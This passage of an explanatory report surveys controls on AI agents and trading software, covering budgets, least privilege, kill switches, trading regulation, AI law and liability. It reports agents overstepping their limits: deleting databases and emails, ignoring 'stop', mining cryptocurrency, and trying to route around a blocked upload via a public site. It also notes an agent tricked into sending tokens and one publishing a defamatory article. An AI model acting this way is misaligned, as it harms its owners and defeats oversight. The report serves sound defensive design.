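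Stopping a task at the limit can waste nearly finished work, so some designs act earlier. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for running several coding agents together, recommends a warning at 80% of the limit, slower calls at 90% and a full stop at 100%. Other designs forecast the final cost while the task is running. A spending gate in *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) paused a task when its estimated chance of going over budget exceeded 50%. Across 20,000 test transactions, the gate caught 74% of the runaway ones and cut total spending by 9.3%, but it also paused 4.1% of the transactions that would have finished within budget. Raising the threshold to 90% reduced those false alarms to 2.0% but saved less on the most expensive transactions.

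*Least privilege* removes an agent's ability to take an action at all. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes an agent whose owner wanted to scan a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers for a job that a $10-a-month server could have handled, and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. InfoQ attributes the incident to a credential that let the agent create servers without restriction. An account rule against expensive server types would have blocked the request.

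Least privilege requires someone to work out what access each task needs, and the agent will stop whenever a task needs access they did not foresee. It may also look for a way around the restriction, as the PocketOS agent did. At Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the automatic check blocked the attempt.

Some measures reduce the permanent loss from a mistake without preventing the mistake itself. *Delayed deletion* hides the data at once and erases it only after a waiting period. That period has to be longer than the owner takes to notice the deletion. With a 48-hour delay, data deleted on Friday evening would be permanently erased before the office opened on Monday. The owner also pays for the extra storage and needs another way to erase data that has to be removed immediately.

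A *separate backup* is a copy that the agent's credentials cannot change. The owner can still lose whatever changed since the last copy, which is up to a day's work with nightly backups and was three months' work with the backup PocketOS first fell back on. More frequent copies cost more, and somebody has to test occasionally that they restore properly. Backups and delayed deletion both lower L in the decision rule, so an owner who has them can let the agent delete files without asking, but they cannot reverse a payment or recall an email.

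Controls, like agents, should *fail closed*. If the software that checks actions crashes or cannot find its rules, it should refuse the action. In Fatmi's tests, the prototype refused or postponed the action in all 200 trials that involved a timeout or a kill switch. But with this design, a fault in the checker halts every agent that depends on it. When Claude Code's automatic check refuses an action, the agent may try a safer approach, but after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user. If no user is there to answer, the process ends.

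A *kill switch* has to work from outside the agent, for instance by cancelling its credentials or ending its process. Typing "stop" into the conversation does not count. The Meta director tried that, and the agent kept deleting her emails. The switch also needs a trigger, and a person may take minutes to decide that something is wrong. An automatic trigger, such as an abnormal rate of orders, is faster but will sometimes halt a legitimate burst of activity. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If a trading program is stopped after it buys shares but before it places the trade that protects them, the firm is left exposed. Staff can also override a working switch, as the Goldman employee did.

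### A $500 budget and a $200 million cap

The known figures for two incidents allow a rough estimate of what a limit would have saved, assuming each loss built up at a constant rate.

On Churchill's rounded figures, the ledger agent made about 4.2 calls a second at about $3.33 each. A $500 budget would have run out after

$500 ÷ $3.33 ≈ 150 calls, and 150 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 36 seconds

The firm would have saved about 99% of the bill. The agent might still have disrupted some live transactions, because it could write to the billing databases during those 36 seconds. For the limit to hold, the software would also have had to set money aside before each call. If it counted only finished calls and 30 more were in progress when the money ran out, the firm would have paid another $100.

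Knight's gross position, which adds the shares bought and the shares sold short instead of letting them offset each other, was about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. A $200 million cap on it would have taken effect after

$200 million ÷ $6.65 billion × 2,700 seconds ≈ 81 seconds

By then the router would have made about 120,000 trades. If Knight had lost about 7% of this smaller position, as it did of the full one, the loss would have been around $14 million instead of more than $460 million. It might have been even lower, since fewer orders would have moved prices less.

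The constant rate is a convenient assumption and probably wrong in detail, because trading is uneven after the market opens. This affects the estimated time more than the dollar amount. If the position had grown twice as fast, the cap would have taken effect in about 40 seconds, but still at $200 million.

The cap would have needed up-to-date data, though, because the position was growing by roughly $2.5 million a second. A cap that relied on figures ten seconds old would have let through another $25 million. Checking orders as they left the router would have avoided the lag in Knight's position monitor.

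At the same rate, the $2 million limit on Knight's account for unmatched trades would have taken effect in less than a second if any software had enforced it.

### Matching the measure to the incident

In most of the incidents described earlier, a simple limit would have been enough, and the principal or the platform could have set it without knowing how the agent would fail. Knight could have capped its positions without foreseeing that Power Peg would restart. This answers much of the defenders' argument for a human reviewer, because a cap on the amount stops many absurd actions that nobody thought to write a specific rule against. A person is still needed where the harm depends on what the action means. For example, a payment limit cannot detect that Fowler wanted a price rather than a carton of eggs.

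Choosing the limit is difficult. If it is too low, it stops legitimate work, and the owner will be tempted to raise it after every false alarm until it no longer stops anything. Goldman's pre-market price check allowed such a wide range that it let the $1 orders through. Past use can guide the choice. If a ledger agent normally costs $40 a day and has never cost more than $180, a $500 daily budget leaves it plenty of room and still prevents a $50,000 bill.

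Some losses, such as Zillow's small overpayments on many homes, would fall below any sensible limit. Wang and colleagues also warn that an approval checkpoint would miss some of the failures in their collection.

The judgements in the table are more certain for some incidents than for others. Delayed deletion was clearly feasible for PocketOS, since Railway added it to the older interface after the incident. The judgement about Lobstar Wilde is less certain, since its owner had deliberately let it act freely and might have refused a cap.

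| Incident | Measure that would probably have stopped it | Cost of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A cap on gross positions, checked as orders leave the router | It could halt customers' genuine orders on a busy day, and a cap set too high would allow a larger loss |
| The ledger agent | A $500 budget, checked before each call | An unusually large reconciliation would stop until someone raised the budget |
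| Lobstar Wilde | A cap on each transfer and on the daily total | The owner would have to approve larger gifts |
| PocketOS | Delayed deletion on every interface | The customer would pay for extra storage and could not erase sensitive data at once |
| Replit | Separate test and live databases, with the agent limited to the test copy | Someone would have to move each change to the live app |
| Operator's eggs | Approval for each purchase, enforced by the payment software | The user would get a prompt for every purchase and might stop reading them |

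## The rules for automated trading

Most owners of AI agents can choose whether to set hard limits, but securities brokers cannot. US rules have required such limits on brokers' orders since 2011, and the EU and the UK have similar rules. These rules require firms to set limits, test and monitor their software, and make identified people responsible for it, but they do not require a person to approve each order.

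### The US market access rule

Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers use their connection. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, also applied it to brokers that run alternative trading systems. Before the rule, some brokers gave customers "naked access", which let orders reach the exchange in the broker's name without passing through the broker's checks. The rule's purpose, as quoted in the SEC's order on Knight, includes stopping firms from endangering "their own financial condition".

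The rule's full text, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), is about a page long. The table compares its main provisions with the breaches the SEC found at Knight.

| Provision | What the broker must do | Breach found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Overall system | Establish, document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks | Incomplete written description, and inadequate procedures for installing code and responding to incidents |
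| (c)(1)(i) Financial thresholds | Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital threshold | No firm-wide threshold that could block orders |
| (c)(1)(ii) Erroneous orders | Reject orders that exceed price or size limits or appear to be duplicates | No adequate check just before orders left the router |
| (c)(2) Regulatory controls | Block orders that break trading rules, restrict access to approved people, and send trade reports to surveillance staff at once | None |
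| (d) Control | Keep the controls under its own direct and exclusive control | None |
| (e)(1) Review | Review the controls' effectiveness at least once a year | Reviews that did not adequately consider a router malfunction |
| (e)(2) Certification | Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | A certificate that referred only to "processes" |

The thresholds have to apply to the total, because a firm can exceed its capital through thousands of small orders. The total also has to include orders still waiting to trade. Suppose a desk has a $10 million limit, holds $8 million of shares and has sent orders for another $5 million. A check that counts only the shares it holds shows $2 million of room left, but if all the orders trade, the desk will be $3 million over its limit. Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not count waiting orders.

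A customer's credit threshold mainly protects the broker, which has to pay for the trade if the customer cannot. A wealthy customer's agent could therefore make a ruinous mistake without reaching the threshold. The price and size checks offer some protection, but they will not stop an order that is normal for the market and far too large for that customer.

The broker cannot leave the financial checks to its customers. It may sign a written contract that lets a customer run specific regulatory checks if that customer is also a registered broker and knows the final client better than the original broker does. The original broker remains responsible for those checks.

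### Why monitoring was not enough

The rule requires controls that prevent an order from entering the market, but Knight's position monitor showed only completed trades. Even if it had raised an alert and staff had responded instantly and without error, they could have stopped only later orders. The SEC found that a tool unable to block orders could not satisfy the threshold requirement.

Elsewhere at Knight, certain strategies in one trading group already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. As part of the settlement, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including whether firm-wide capital thresholds would automatically block orders before they traded.

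The certification failure was less serious. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error, and eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. They all believed the firm was compliant, so better wording would not have stopped the router, though a proper review before the signature might have. The chief executive knew that staff were still adding important systems to the written description of the controls.

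Firms had little official guidance on what counted as "reasonably designed". For that reason, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advised other brokers to study the order. In April 2014, SEC staff published *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls*, but the answers are the staff's views and do not bind the Commission.

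### The European rules

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have resilient systems, trading limits, controls against erroneous orders, and a plan for system failures. Firms must also tell regulators that they use algorithms, and regulators can ask for details of their strategies and limits.

Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which regulators often call RTS 6, sets out these duties in detail and has applied since January 2018. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must test it in an environment separate from the live one. The firm must also limit how many instruments the algorithm trades, its positions, the price, value and number of its orders, and how many venues it uses. For each material software change, the firm must record who made it, who approved it, when, and what changed.

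Once the algorithm is running, every order has to pass several pre-trade controls:

- Price collars block orders outside a set price range.
- Caps on value and volume block unusually large orders.
- Message limits stop the firm from sending too many instructions to an exchange.
- Execution throttles disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on.

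Firms have to count each order towards these limits as soon as they send it, which closes the gap in Knight's position limits. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's securities markets authority (ESMA) also expects firms to check child orders against the original order. Suppose an algorithm splits an order for 5,000 shares into child orders of 500. An eleventh child order is small enough to pass a size check, but it would bring the total to 5,500, so a cumulative check rejects it. ESMA says the check is meant to prevent loops in the algorithm, like the one Power Peg was stuck in.

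The Regulation also requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor the algorithm in real time, with alerts appearing within five seconds. At its average rate, Knight made about 7,400 trades and took on $12 million of unwanted positions in five seconds. If staff had then taken two minutes to stop the router, the positions would have reached about $300 million, less than a twentieth of the final total.

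Firms must have "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It cannot reverse completed trades, and would not by itself stop a faulty program from sending new orders, so the Regulation also requires arrangements for shutting the program down without disrupting the market. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order. Knight's staff could not quickly trace the positions in the firm's account for unmatched trades.

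Every year the firm has to assess its own compliance, and its risk function writes a validation report for senior management to approve. The firm also has to test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months.

### Where a person has to decide

The EU text requires a person's decision at several points, but not for ordinary orders. Someone designated by senior management must authorise a new or substantially updated algorithm, and someone similarly designated must review any material change to the live system. If a throttle disables a strategy, it stays off until a designated employee restarts it.

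The rules come closest to requiring human approval when a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked. The risk function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. Such overrides must be temporary, limited to a specific trade and reserved for exceptional circumstances.

The US rule involves people even less directly. A broker must approve the people and accounts that can use its trading systems, and its chief executive must certify the controls each year, but neither requirement calls for anyone to review an order before it trades.

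The EU rules do not require traders to approve each order, and a firm that chooses to have them do so must still comply with the rules, including those on automatic controls. ESMA treats such a firm as engaged in algorithmic trading because a computer has determined the price, timing or size of the orders, even though a trader authorises them.

ESMA's advice on blocks is relevant to Citigroup's mistaken order, even though ESMA does not supervise UK firms. ESMA says that a block a trader can override does not count as a hard block, and that traders must not get around a limit by splitting an order. It also recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. A trader who had to retype a value of $444 billion would have been more likely to notice the mistake than one who could dismiss 711 alerts at once.

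### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the EU's detailed rules after Brexit and supplements them with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains in *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. In August 2025 the FCA published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many had placed them on an internal server to block orders that breached a limit before they left the firm, a point at which Knight had no check.

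The weaknesses were mostly in how firms tested and managed their software. Some firms ran unsophisticated simulations or did not seem to test a wide enough range of market conditions. Some had not recorded who was responsible for a control, and compliance staff at some firms understood the algorithms too poorly to challenge the traders. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, adds that the FCA required two firms to give attestations, or formal assurances of improvement.

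The finding on pre-trade controls is encouraging, but the FCA based its review on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. The review does not describe sending faulty orders through the firms' systems to test whether the controls would block them. Knight's own reviews had also found its controls satisfactory.

### What regulators say about AI

Neither MiFID II nor the 2017 Regulation mentions AI specifically. ESMA says in a non-binding briefing that some firms now use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then act on, often without human intervention. ESMA tells firms to consider this risk when they design their pre-trade controls and to cover AI in their annual self-assessment. Firms also have to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently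 class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although its list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually.

The existing order limits should work just as well on AI agents, but testing is harder to adapt. The Regulation requires methods that ensure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", but a firm cannot check an AI agent condition by condition, as it can with a fixed rule. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

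British officials have gone further and questioned whether the current rules are enough. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed AI agents in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". According to Computer Weekly, she also said that firms will not be able to rely on a guarantee of human oversight. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that the Bank is exploring market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches in case faulty AI systems threaten financial stability. A firm's own kill switch would do little if many firms' agents sold in response to the same event.

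In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi (2026), said that accountability must remain clear as agents begin to carry out transactions, and that traditional rule-making will not work in some areas. The existing trading rules already partly settle who is accountable, since a firm that buys an algorithm from a vendor remains fully responsible for complying with them.

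### Trading halts and cancelled trades

Exchanges also have protections, designed mainly to keep the market orderly. The European Commission's *Regulatory technical standards specifying organisational requirements of trading venues* (2016) supplements the part of MiFID II that requires exchanges to have resilient systems and maintain orderly trading. EU exchanges must be able to halt trading after a sharp price move and, in exceptional cases, cancel trades.

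In the US, price bands introduced after Knight's loss stop shares from trading too far from their recent average price. For most large companies' shares, the band is normally 5% above and below that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands limit how far a faulty program can push the price, and the pause gives staff time to find the program, but the firm is still left with whatever it has already bought.

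Cancelling a trade can remove the position, but exchanges do it sparingly because the other party needs to know that the trade will stand. A seller may already have spent the money or bought something else. US exchanges cancel "clearly erroneous" trades only when the price was far enough from the market price. On the day of Knight's error, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six of the 154 stocks, all at prices at least 30% away from the opening price. Goldman recovered much more because its options orders were at obviously wrong prices.

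A firm can therefore lose a lot of money without triggering either protection. Suppose a faulty program buys 1 million shares of a stock that was trading at $20. Its orders gradually push the price up to $21, and it pays $20.50 on average. When the buying stops, the price falls back to $20 and the firm has lost $500,000. No trade was more than 5% above the original price, so an exchange that requires a 10% difference before cancelling trades would not cancel any of them. If the price rose slowly enough, the moving price band would not cause a pause either.

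### Whether the rules work

The rules did not prevent the best-known losses. The main rules that applied to Knight had been in force for more than a year when its router failed, Goldman's error came a year later, and Citigroup was subject to the more detailed UK rules in 2022. But in each case, regulators found that the firm lacked adequate controls. The cases are therefore better evidence of poor compliance than of a flaw in the idea of automatic limits. They also suggest that a firm can believe and certify that it complies, and learn that it does not only after an error.

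Later enforcement cases are a poor measure of self-inflicted incidents. *SEC Settles Proceedings Against High Frequency Trader for Market Structure Rule Violations* (Lumb, 2015) describes charges against Latour Trading under the same rule. Latour paid a $5 million penalty and gave up more than $3 million in profits, exchange rebates and interest, without admitting or denying the findings. But unlike Knight, which lost money, Latour had profited from its non-compliant orders at other traders' expense. Exchanges also enforce the rule, and WilmerHale notes that Nasdaq and the Chicago Board Options Exchange had each brought a case before the SEC brought its first.

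Official incident counts are too broad to show much about whether the rules work. The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) says that wholesale market firms reported 170 operational incidents in 2025, and that failures at outside suppliers caused 26% of them. It does not say how many involved erroneous orders. A fall in reported errors would not prove that the rules had worked either, because trading software and exchanges' own protections have also changed since 2010.

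Prevented losses are even harder to count. When a control rejects an order, no trade takes place, and the firm has little reason to publish the event. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the mistaken order, but the firm would not have lost that much without them, since the trader cancelled nearly all of the rest. Counting a firm's blocked orders would also overstate its errors, because some of those orders are large but intended.

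Very large losses are too rare to show a trend. If losses on Knight's scale happened once a decade on average, there would be about a 25% chance of none in the next 14 years, even if controls did not improve. Smaller errors would be more informative. ESMA expects firms to record how often each pre-trade control is triggered, so regulators could ask for these figures and have firms classify a sample of the triggers as true errors or false alarms.

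### Cost and loose limits

One objection to the rules is that separate test systems, independent monitoring and annual reports are expensive, especially for small firms, which have fewer trades over which to spread the expense. Another is that checks delay orders slightly, which matters to firms that compete on speed. Making the checks compulsory removes most of the competitive disadvantage, because a broker can no longer attract customers by skipping them.

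Regulators mostly respond to the expense by tailoring requirements to the firm. The US rule requires "reasonably designed" controls and lets the SEC grant exemptions. ESMA accepts less extensive testing for simpler algorithms, and a firm can omit a pre-trade control that does not suit its trading if it justifies this in its self-assessment. In its 2026 priorities, the FCA promises "fewer prescriptive or pre-emptive checks" but still expects robust trading controls.

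Industry objections have sometimes changed the rules more substantially. In 2015 the US futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed detailed requirements for automated traders. Firms objected to the cost and to the possibility of officials inspecting their source code. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead.

Firms need these rules partly because they don't bear all the harm their software causes. Knight's orders moved prices for other investors, and a broker that fails can leave its trading partners unpaid. ESMA gives the risk to the wider market as a reason for its guidance. A broker that can lose $460 million, as Knight did, already has a strong reason to control its software, and Knight's $12 million penalty added less than 3% to its loss. But the annual review also makes managers consider rare failures that they might otherwise ignore because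 nothing has gone wrong yet.

Limits can also be too loose to prevent harm. The US rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and the EU Regulation requires caps on "uncommonly large" orders, but neither gives a number. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had set its limits too high to be effective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading. The SEC linked the firm's weak controls to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

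ESMA wants firms to justify their order limits with data and update them as markets change. A single limit set by regulators would not work, because an order that is trivial for a large company's shares could overwhelm the market for a small company's. ESMA also expects the risk and compliance functions to help set hard blocks, since traders have an interest in limits that never block their orders. If a limit has not blocked an order in years, the firm may make few mistakes, or the limit may be far too high. Sending oversized orders through a test copy of the system would help the firm find out which.

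## The rules for AI agents and who bears the loss

Outside automated trading, few rules specify what limits a firm must put on an agent. Even for brokers, most of what regulators have published about AI agents is advice. The law on who pays for an agent's mistakes mostly predates AI agents.

### FINRA's advice and its binding rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit organisation, writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA (2025) listed agents acting "without human validation and approval" among the risks of generative AI. It also listed agents that exceed the authority their user gave them or meant to give them, and agents whose many steps are hard to trace afterwards.

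FINRA says firms may want to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a person in the loop, how to track what the agent does, and how to restrict it. It does not say which actions need a person's approval, and it states that the report creates no new legal requirements. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, repeats that disclaimer in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* and describes six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore, including ones that devise trading strategies and execute the trades.

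A newer edition of the FINRA oversight report came out on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The suggested safeguards are now more specific and include narrow access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A broker that followed the last suggestion could not use the trade-execution agents on Ruppert's list.

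FINRA's Rule 3110, on the other hand, binds every member firm. It requires a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to make the firm comply with securities law and FINRA's rules. A licensed supervisor has to review the firm's securities transactions, but may do so after the trade and concentrate on the riskier ones, so this review is not human approval as defined earlier. A broker that lets an agent place orders must be able to show how it supervises those orders, but it can largely choose the method. If the agent wastes the broker's money without breaking a securities rule, Rule 3110 probably does not help.

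### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to halt the system with a "stop" button or a similar control.

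These rules don't require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. On that timetable, no supplier has to comply with Article 14 yet.

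Most of the agents described so far would not be covered even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and running safety functions in the electricity supply. It does not include algorithmic trading, making payments or writing code. An agent that decides who gets a loan would therefore be high-risk, while one that pays out the money probably would not. The same coding agent could be outside the list at one company and part of a high-risk system at another, depending on what it controls.

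Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to protect the deploying firm from financial loss. A stop button would still be useful to the firm, but the firm may not know when to press it. The Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that deployers have to judge this by monitoring the system against its supplier's instructions.

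### Singapore and the US banking agencies

Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, as Perez notes. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data before deployment, and to require human approval at checkpoints, particularly for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also advises them to check whether the people approving actions still do so effectively. The framework's advice is closer than FINRA's questions or Article 14 to the measures that would have stopped the earlier incidents, but a firm can ignore it without penalty.

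The country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published draft guidelines on AI risk for consultation in November 2025. The draft covers AI agents and proposes a 12-month transition. Under it, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much harm each could do, and apply controls in proportion, with the board and senior managers responsible for the result. The regulator's guidelines are not legally binding, but the regulator considers compliance when it assesses an institution.

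US banks have long followed guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the 2011 version of this guidance. The new version is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because the technology is changing so quickly. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, so examiners can object to a reckless deployment, but the guidance banks know best no longer covers how to validate an agent.

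Validation may not be enough. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes a "Verifiability Gap" between the evidence a bank needs to justify a decision and the evidence it can still produce later. In an experiment with credit data, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, which was enough to cross the threshold for a loan. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce or explain the earlier refusal.

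Banks often rent their models, so the provider can change a model while the bank's own settings stay the same. A principal who wants compensation needs records from the day of the incident to show that the agent disobeyed a clear instruction, because rerunning the task on a newer model may give a different result.

| Rule or guidance | Does it bind? | Whom it mainly protects | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
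| FINRA's oversight reports | No | Investors, brokers and markets | Governance, with suggested limits on access |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes, for US brokers | Investors and markets | Supervision, including review of transactions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, once it applies | People whose health, safety or rights are at risk | The means to oversee, override and stop a system |
| Singapore's framework for agents | No | Users, the public and the deploying organisation | Limits on access, and approval at chosen checkpoints |
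| Singapore's draft financial guidelines | Not as law | Financial institutions and their customers | Governance and proportionate controls |
| US model-risk guidance | No, and it excludes AI agents | Banks and their depositors | Governance |

### When an agent's mistake binds its principal

In the US, a person or company usually cannot escape a contract on the grounds that software made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or read its terms. The drafters' commentary treats the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters had fairly simple software in mind, but they expected that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts to adapt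 the definition.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in Canada in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, though another page of the airline's website gave the correct rule. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

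The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision has limited legal weight because the tribunal handles small disputes and does not set binding precedent. The chatbot also only gave information and did not buy or delete anything. But the reasoning probably extends to agents that act, since a firm that is responsible for what its software tells customers can hardly deny responsibility for what the software sells them. The firm would then bear the loss when its agent harms an outsider, as Air Canada did.

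### Banks, brokers and AI providers

Payment law protects customers much better against thieves than against their own agents. A US consumer who promptly reports a stolen debit card loses at most $50. But the rules do not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to refuse that person's transfers. A bank could argue that this exception also covers an agent that was given the consumer's password. The consumer might reply that software is not a "person", but if the agent is only a tool, the transfer looks like the consumer's own. Courts have not settled the question.

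Under European law, the test is whether the payer consented to the payment, which may give a customer more room to dispute a charge. For example, someone who authorised an agent to buy groceries did not obviously consent to the purchase of a television. In the US, business accounts generally have less protection than consumer accounts. If a payment order passes the security checks that a firm agreed with its bank, the firm usually bears the loss.

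Brokers' agreements generally make customers responsible for every order sent with their credentials. AI providers also limit their liability. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that cap, a firm that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, less than 5% of a $50,000 cloud bill. The firm would first have to establish that the provider was liable.

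New EU product liability rules will give consumers slightly more protection. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, and cover the destruction of personal data. If a defective agent deletes someone's family photos, that person may have a claim against the agent's maker. The rules exclude purely financial losses and data used for work, so they would not have helped PocketOS or the owner of an emptied trading account.

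### A hundred units instead of ten

Suppose a small US workshop tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 10 sensors at $40 each. The agent orders 100 from an online shop and pays $4,000 instead of $400. The shop's software accepts the order, so the workshop most likely has a binding contract for 100 sensors.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software cancel by acting promptly and returning the goods, if the software offered no chance to correct the mistake. But here the workshop's own software made the mistake, and most online shops show a confirmation page anyway. General contract law may also release a buyer when the seller knew or should have known about the error, but an order for 100 sensors looks deliberate from the outside, as Everbright's orders did.

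The workshop's loss then depends on what it bought and who is willing to take it back. The table shows three kinds of purchase at the same price and quantity.

| What the agent bought | Who could undo the purchase | Loss on the extra 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The shop, which accepts returns for a 15% fee plus $60 shipping | $540 + $60 = $600 |
| Shares | The exchange, but only if the price was clearly wrong. The workshop sells them at $39 | 90 × $1 = $90, plus trading costs |
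| Tokens on a blockchain | Only the seller, who does not reply. The workshop sells them at $20 | 90 × $20 = $1,800 |

A card company would probably not reverse the $4,000 charge, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. No card company or bank can reverse the token transfer, so it is final unless the recipient sends the tokens back.

If the workshop pays $20 a month for the agent, a cap of twelve months' fees would limit any claim against the provider to $240. That would not cover the loss on the sensors even if the provider accepted full responsibility. A $500 limit on the workshop's card would have blocked the order.

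### Insurance from the provider's own deposit

*Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes a quicker form of compensation. The company that runs an agent makes specific promises about it, such as "no payment above $500", and locks money in a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when its conditions are met. Each broken promise has a fixed payout. If the company deposits 1 ether and each payout is 0.1 ether, the deposit covers ten claims before someone has to top it up.

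As the agent works, software records its actions and approvals and sends the user signed fingerprints that reveal any later change to those records. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails. The provider has three days to give its records to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, or if the records don't match the fingerprints, the user wins. This addresses the problem that the company facing a claim usually holds the evidence.

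In tests on three sets of simulated tasks, the system found a breach in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one (63.6%). When the researchers had the agents record information such as user consent in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8%. The system raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without a breach.

Most of the breaches were successful attacks by outsiders, and the system caught more than 90% of those, which raised the average. In the other two sets, where agents broke workplace or customer-service rules, it caught only 52 of 282 breaches (18%) with ordinary records and 167 (59%) with structured ones. Those tasks are closer to self-inflicted incidents, so the lower figures are a better guide to how the system would handle such incidents.

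The researchers also examined nine real cases and concluded that the system could have covered some form of eight of them if the right records had existed.

| Case | What a promise could check | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Permission before the deletion | The provider must have listed the database tool as destructive |
| The Meta director's inbox | Permission for each deletion | If the agent used a typed system command, the record would not show which emails it deleted |
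| The home directory deleted by GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval of the exact command | The check cannot tell which files the command will delete |
| Alibaba's ROME agent, which mined cryptocurrency without permission | Connections to computers outside a list | It misses connections opened inside a system command |
| OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through a software repository | Whether agents only read from the repository | It needs a record of each operation and its result |
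| Bankrbot, which an attacker tricked into sending about $150,000 in tokens | The recipient and the amount | It needs a record of both |
| Lobstar Wilde | A payment cap or a list of recipients | It needs structured payment records |
| An OpenAI agent that uploaded a workbook to a public site | Upload destinations outside a list | The current software cannot extract destinations from arbitrary code |
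| An agent that published an article attacking a software maintainer | Nothing | Whether an article is defamatory is a matter of judgement |

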